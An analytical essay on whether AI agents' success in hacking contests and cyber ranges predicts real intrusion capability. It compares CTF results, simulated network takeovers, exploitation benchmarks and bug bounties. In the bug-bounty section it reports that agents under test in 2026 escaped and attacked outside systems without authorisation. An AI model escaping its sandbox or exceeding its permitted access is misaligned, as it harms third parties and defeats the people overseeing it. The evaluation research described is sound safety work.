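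Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' cost comparison between CAI and people is a poor guide. Over 54 exercises, they put the cost at $109 for CAI and $17,218 for humans, a ratio of 156. On the Hack The Box challenges, the human cost is an hourly rate multiplied by the same erratic first-solve times that made CAI look 21,975 times faster than a person. Three challenges rated "very easy", with times of two to five days, account for about $11,000 of the human total, and without them the ratio drops to roughly 57.

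The $109 also understates the cost of elicitation. It covers only model charges, and only for the best combination of model and agent design on each challenge. It excludes the runs needed to find those combinations, and finding them is most of the work of elicitation.

### Contests in which everyone builds an agent

AI Village's HalCTF came close to giving every team the same model. Under the rules in the *HalCTF Player Preview*, a team uploads its agent as a software container, and the organisers run it in a sandbox that can reach only the target, the flag server and a shared model service. Teams can't use their own accounts with AI companies, and nobody can message the agent once it starts. The organisers log what the agent does.

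Teams without an agent could use a ready-made one and add their own prompt. At each step, the model gives one line of reasoning and one action, either a shell command or a flag, and the agent returns the output. The agent blocks a command that was just tried, and after two wrong flags in a row it steers the model back to investigating. When the conversation gets too long, it drops old output but keeps the challenge description, which is the kind of trimming Claude needed at the server with the animated aquarium.

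The ready-made agent may be the most useful part of the contest for testing premise 5. If the organisers ran it on every challenge with each model, they could measure the elicitation gap by comparing how many challenges it solved with how many the best team solved using the same model. The published accounts of the contest give rankings but not this comparison.

The scoring also discourages teams from showing the most that AI can do. The service offers mostly small open models, and teams get a bonus for using a smaller one and a penalty for using a larger one or unusually many tokens in a run. Suppose, with invented multipliers, that an agent on a small model solves 8 challenges worth 100 points each and gets 1.5 times the points, while an agent on a large model solves 12 and gets 0.8 times. The first scores 1,200 and the second 960, although the second showed more capability. HalCTF rewards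 efficient elicitation, which helps in estimating what attackers with little money could do, but a sponsor trying to find the most a frontier model can do would want the opposite incentives.

Unlimited resubmission is another complication. A team can watch its agent fail, change the prompt and run it again, so the final agent may contain a lot of the team's own knowledge of the targets. According to a company account in 서울신문, EQST, which came fifth, matched models to types of challenge, adjusted how its agents behaved, and used points and difficulty to decide which challenges to attack first. These choices by experienced hackers contributed to the score along with the model.

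About 200 teams took part, far more than the handful at AI vs. Humans. Free model access, a working starter agent, and the contest's location at the largest hacking conference probably helped attract them.

University contests have tried other rules. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) let teams choose any model and offered up to $100 a month in credits. Teams had to hand over their code and the full record of each solve, and prompts couldn't contain solutions from human players. These are good conditions for premise 3. However, the contest's 50 challenges came from NYU CTF Bench, and they are years old and have public solutions. The rules disqualify any model whose training data included the flags, but neither the students nor the organisers can inspect a commercial model's training data.

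Fixed tasks also invite overfitting, in which developers tune an agent to the challenges they can see. The leaderboard for Berkeley RDI's *AgentCTF x AgentXploit*, a contest that closed in March 2026, lists a public score and a full score for each team, and the full score presumably includes tasks that the teams couldn't see. The top five averaged 4.44 on the public score and 3.96 on the full one. DeoGaze had the best public score of the five, 4.9, but its full score was 4.0, and it finished behind Lyraix AI, which scored 4.2 on both. Sponsors of elicitation bounties should therefore pay for results on hidden tasks, because they may otherwise reward agents that work only on the examples.

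Imperial College London's September 2026 hackathon in Singapore had a week-long online stage followed by a short on-site final. In the online stage, teams developed agents against live challenges, using a starter kit that showed them how to fetch challenges and submit flags. They used the same kit in the final. If the final used new challenges, a drop in a team's performance between the two stages would measure how far it had tuned its agent to the first set.

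### Combined designs

Anthropic entered contests itself, partly because, it says, a contest also tests how well its staff can draw out the existing model's full range of abilities. Long contests also exposed weaknesses in Claude that a short challenge in a container wouldn't, such as losing track of the task after hours of summarising. A developer that enters a contest can compare its score with its private results for the same model, which outsiders can't do. Anthropic hasn't published that comparison.

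Google let players in a contest at DEF CON use Sec-Gemini, its AI agent for security work. It reports that 77% of those who answered a survey found the agent "very helpful" or "extremely helpful". The survey doesn't measure how many more challenges players solved with the agent, but Google also learned how people outside its own team tried to use it. Google was already building some of what it learned into the next version.

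Letting many outside teams work with an unreleased model would test premise 5 best. Developers already give such models to a few chosen testers, including government institutes and contractors like Irregular, but each is one team with its own assumptions. HalCTF's architecture would allow more teams to take part. The developer could host the model and run the teams' agents in a sandbox on hidden challenges, alongside its own harness with the same number of attempts. Teams would never get a copy of the model, and every call to it would be recorded. The developer would have to let strangers' code use a capable hacking model before its safeguards were ready, and the sandbox would need to be very secure. The developer would also have to pay more than most contest prizes, which wouldn't cover five weeks of skilled work.

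There is little evidence that a contest result has changed a developer's formal assessment of a model. The contests clearly changed how Anthropic's red team worked. The team rebuilt Claude's set-up between its two defence contests, and Keane Lucas later gave a DEF CON talk on keeping Claude coherent for more than 16 hours. But in its account of the seven contests, Anthropic doesn't mention raising a risk level, rerunning an evaluation or revising a published score.

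The closest thing to a revision came on 19 March 2025, three days after AI vs. Humans ended, when Anthropic published a narrower claim about reverse engineering than the one in the system card. The contest may have prompted the change, but Anthropic gives no reason for it, and the two texts had different purposes.

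## Whether contest skill carries over to attacks on real systems

If a contest proved that a developer had underestimated how many flags its model could find, the result would matter to the public mainly if the model could also do more damage outside contests (premise 6). Contest challenges differ from company networks because organisers design every challenge to be solvable within a few days.

### A challenge and an intrusion compared

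Include Security, a company that breaks into clients' systems with their permission, compares that work with contests. A contestant looks for one flag along a route the author planned, while a tester searches a large system for every flaw that matters. The contest server confirms a flag at once, but a tester who finds a page that anyone can read without logging in has to work out whether the client meant it to be public, and such false alarms are common. A challenge might be a 200-line encryption script, whereas a client's code can run to millions of lines, some of which the tester can't see or run. The tester must also explain how serious each finding is and avoid systems the client hasn't agreed to have tested.

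The company sells testing by people, so it benefits from concluding that people are still necessary. A professional tester also has a harder job than a criminal in some ways. A criminal needs only one way in, writes no report, ignores the agreed scope, and usually knows when he has succeeded because his commands run on the victim's machine. In these respects, a real attack is closer to a CTF than a professional test is. But someone may also be trying to catch the criminal.

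| | CTF challenge | Professional test | Criminal intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One flag, on a planned route | Every flaw that matters | Any route to something valuable |
| Confirmation | Immediate | Often depends on what the client intended | Usually immediate |
| Size | Often one small program | Up to millions of lines of code | A network, mostly unknown at the start |
| Defenders | None in jeopardy contests | Sometimes | Monitoring software, sometimes a security team |
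| Cost of mistakes | Lost time or disqualification | Harm to the client | Discovery and eviction |

Defenders matter more as an attack gets longer. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each step. A one-step attack would then get through 95% of the time, and a 32-step attack 19% of the time. An agent practising on CTFs can scan everything and try every password without consequences.

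The other differences are smaller than they seem, because people can divide a search for flaws into many small tasks that resemble CTFs. Include Security observes that successful AI flaw-hunting often works this way, with the researcher limiting the search to a small piece of code and using past flaws to describe what a new one might look like. For a program with 2,000 files, a script could start one agent per file and ask each for an input that crashes the program. The crash serves as the flag because a machine can check it. Most agents would find nothing, but at a hypothetical $1 each, the whole search would cost $2,000. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge searched real software in a broadly similar way.

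Dividing the work among agents in advance is possible only where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, which rules out flaws that depend on what the owner intended. It also works only for finding flaws. A whole intrusion can't be divided in advance, because what to try on the tenth machine depends on the passwords found on the ninth.

### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute built a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure such chains. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and a full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. There are no defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts.

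Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. This difference would have been hard to predict from easier CTF tasks. UC Today reports that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks and that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well.

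As in the ten-step chains discussed earlier, small chances of failure at each step add up. An agent with a 96% chance of completing each step would finish a 32-step chain 27% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would finish only 3% of the time.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version and 3 for GPT-5.5. If the two Mythos versions were equally good, a gap that large would still appear more than a third of the time. The later version's 3 successes in 10 attempts at Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had failed there, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial ones.

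### Zero Energy

The institute had planted the route through The Last Ones, as a CTF author would. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, had no planted route and much better security. It simulated a research company's network, with separate Windows domains for the office, management and research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had software that detects attacks on individual machines, and most internal traffic was signed or encrypted. The agent started without any login and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research domain's administrator.

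AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. The results, published on 1 December, proved the prediction wrong. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts:

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
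|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 of 12 attempts only about 5% of the time, so the true success rate is probably high. But the test was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Most importantly, no person or AI was watching for intruders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major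 Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre also noted that many real companies may be less secure than the simulated one.

Zero Energy is still a CTF in one respect, since the scrambled password is a secret string that proves success. It shows that recent agents can succeed without a planned route when they have a single checkable goal and nobody interrupts them. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber risk level in September, so the result doesn't show a capability that the developer missed.

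### Cyber time horizons

AISI also measures progress on a larger set of narrow tasks that resemble CTF challenges. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks at 16 minutes for an 80% success rate. Petrov and Volkov's estimate of about an hour used a less strict 50% success rate.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested models on tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time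 of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus estimated a horizon of about three hours at a 50% success rate for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

AISI's completion times were measured with human experts for only a little over a third of its tasks, and the rest are estimates. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, which is now too short to find the limits of some models. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

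These figures don't carry over directly to a chain of steps. GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect on the long narrow tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but it finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million. Some of the drop is expected, since The Last Ones, at 20 hours, is longer than any narrow task.

### Nineteen models against 300 servers

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) required agents to take control of a server because they regard finding a flag as a poor stand-in for an attack. They chose 30 published flaws from 2015 to 2025 that let an attacker run commands remotely. They installed each flawed program on ten servers, alongside one program with no known flaw on five of them and three such programs on the other five.

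The agent got the server's address and some standard tools, including Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks. It had roughly 40 steps or 40 minutes. It succeeded if it got a shell (a live command line on the server) in at least one of three tries.

The 19 models came out between June 2024 and December 2025, and their success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rates. Adding more safe programs to a server reduced success only slightly, so the best agents could usually tell which program to attack.

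The sample is smaller than it seems, because a model that can exploit a flaw on one server can presumably exploit it on most of the other nine. So 69% amounts to about 21 flaws out of 30. The agents also relied heavily on Metasploit's collection of ready-made attacks. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a flaw announced after its training data ended, because Metasploit already had an attack for it. The test therefore mostly measures whether an agent can recognise a known flaw and launch the right attack. Many criminals do this, but solving a new challenge takes a different skill.

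Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) warns that the best score is not a real-world breach rate. Every server in the test had an exploitable flaw. If an attacker tries N servers, a share q of them have such a flaw, and the agent succeeds on a share p of those, the expected number of break-ins is

N × q × p.

With 10,000 servers and a hypothetical q of 2%, an agent with p = 69% would break into 138 servers (1.4%), and one with p = 11% would break into 22 (0.2%). Defenders would lower both numbers, but a weak agent could still find victims if it is cheap enough to run.

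Luo and colleagues attribute most of the strongest models' failures to poor tools or poor tool use rather than poor reasoning, so better harnesses might raise these scores, as they raised some CTF scores. Luo and colleagues also measured only the first break-in, not what an attacker could do afterwards.

### Networks with decoys and defences

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after the first break-in. They built eight networks containing 156 machines, including 113 decoys that lay on no attack route. Some networks had anti-virus software, honeypots (fake targets that reveal an intruder who touches them) or a simulated defender who reacted to noisy scans. Six agents each got up to 500 steps and two hours per network.

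The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code averaged 15.0%, excluding 12 runs in which it refused to continue. When anti-virus software deleted a malicious file, agents could rewrite it and regain access. But they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which would often have exposed a real attack.

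The agents also wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. In one network they broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords they needed next. Liu and colleagues then tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for professional testing, on tasks that every other agent had failed, and it failed them too.

A second part of the study, which used 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, shows how much of the difficulty comes from open search, the first row of the comparison above. Contest authors usually spare players most of this search. GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the flaws when given only the application's address, and 33.0% when also told which pages had flaws and of what type. It detected 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away.

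*CyberPersistBench* (2026) covers keeping access to a machine after breaking in, another stage that most contests leave out. With three attempts per task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 42% of 203 tasks and Kimi K2.6 on 28%. AISI has also tested models on a copy of its own cloud platform with the same detection systems as the live one, and every model found flaws worth fixing.

### Bug bounties and live targets

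Bug bounties are closer to real attacks than capture-the-flag contests are, because the targets are live systems. Tenzai took first place on HackerOne in the third quarter of 2026, a year after XBOW did. SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위* reports that Tenzai used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The targets included the networks of government agencies, banks and airlines, according to Metz.

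These results support premise 6 for finding flaws in real systems. They are weaker evidence about intrusions, because a bounty hunter normally has to stop after proving that a flaw exists. A company can also improve its rank by searching more targets, since its failures don't count. Tenzai's rank reflects its whole system, including its software and whatever its staff did.

After finding a flaw, an attacker must also turn it into a working attack. Pwn2Own, a contest in which entrants demonstrate attacks on current commercial products in front of judges, requires both steps. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests the second step by giving agents real flaws to exploit. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 tasks, while the weaker agents each succeeded on fewer than 15. Opus 4.6 was probably among the weaker agents, since the two leaders were almost certainly the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

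Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, reported a similar split for its next model, GLM-5.3. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but only 54.4% at turning flaws into attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the figures.

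In 2026, agents under test also escaped and broke into outside systems without authorisation, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts. Those incidents show that some agents can attack some real systems nobody had prepared for them, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

### Did contest results come first?

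Agents matched good amateurs in contests in March 2025, but no model finished The Last Ones, a harder test, until April 2026. Testers tend to build harder tests only after models have passed the easier ones, so success in contests would come first whether or not contest skill carries over.

Comparing the same model across settings is more useful. The table uses AISI's narrow tasks where a model has no contest entry.

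| Model | Contest-type result | Result closer to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% to 89% of Cybench in one attempt | Shell on about two-thirds of Luo and colleagues' servers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost everything at BSidesSF, with one player | 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones |
| GPT-5.5 | Five of AISI's six longest tasks, every time | The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | All six, every time | The Last Ones in 3, later 6, of 10 attempts |
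| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks | Below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones |

Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a model that was strong in a contest and much weaker elsewhere. The last two rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models with similar CTF-type scores. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Tenzai's win also used GLM-5.2, so the model's trouble with long chains did not stop it from finding separate flaws in live systems.

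No model in the table did badly on contest-type tasks but well on a cyber range. Contest skill may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a long intrusion, though six models are too few to establish this.

General ability could explain why contest results and attack results improve together. Luo and colleagues found that success on their servers rose with a model's score on LiveBench, a test of general ability, with correlations of 0.89 for the simpler servers and 0.83 for the more crowded ones. If general ability drives both, a high contest score mostly indicates that the model is new and capable, which its developer already knows. To show that contest skill itself predicts attacks, researchers would need to compare models of similar general ability but different contest results, and check whether those with better results also broke into systems more successfully.

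### What offensive headroom can mean

The conclusion that a model has unreported "offensive headroom" could mean that it can find more flags than its developer reported. A contest can show this directly if the first five premises hold.

It could also mean that the model can complete more steps of an intrusion. A contest is poor evidence for that, but a range can measure it. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the 100-million-token limit, so its average of 22 steps understated what it would have completed with a higher limit. The published result already implied this, as AISI pointed out.

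Finally, carrying over could mean that people can do more harm with the model. This depends on things outside the model, such as how many organisations leave old flaws unrepaired, whether anyone watches their networks and whether attackers can get the model without its safeguards. Lower prices can also increase the potential harm, even if capability doesn't improve. A full 100-million-token run on an AISI range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.
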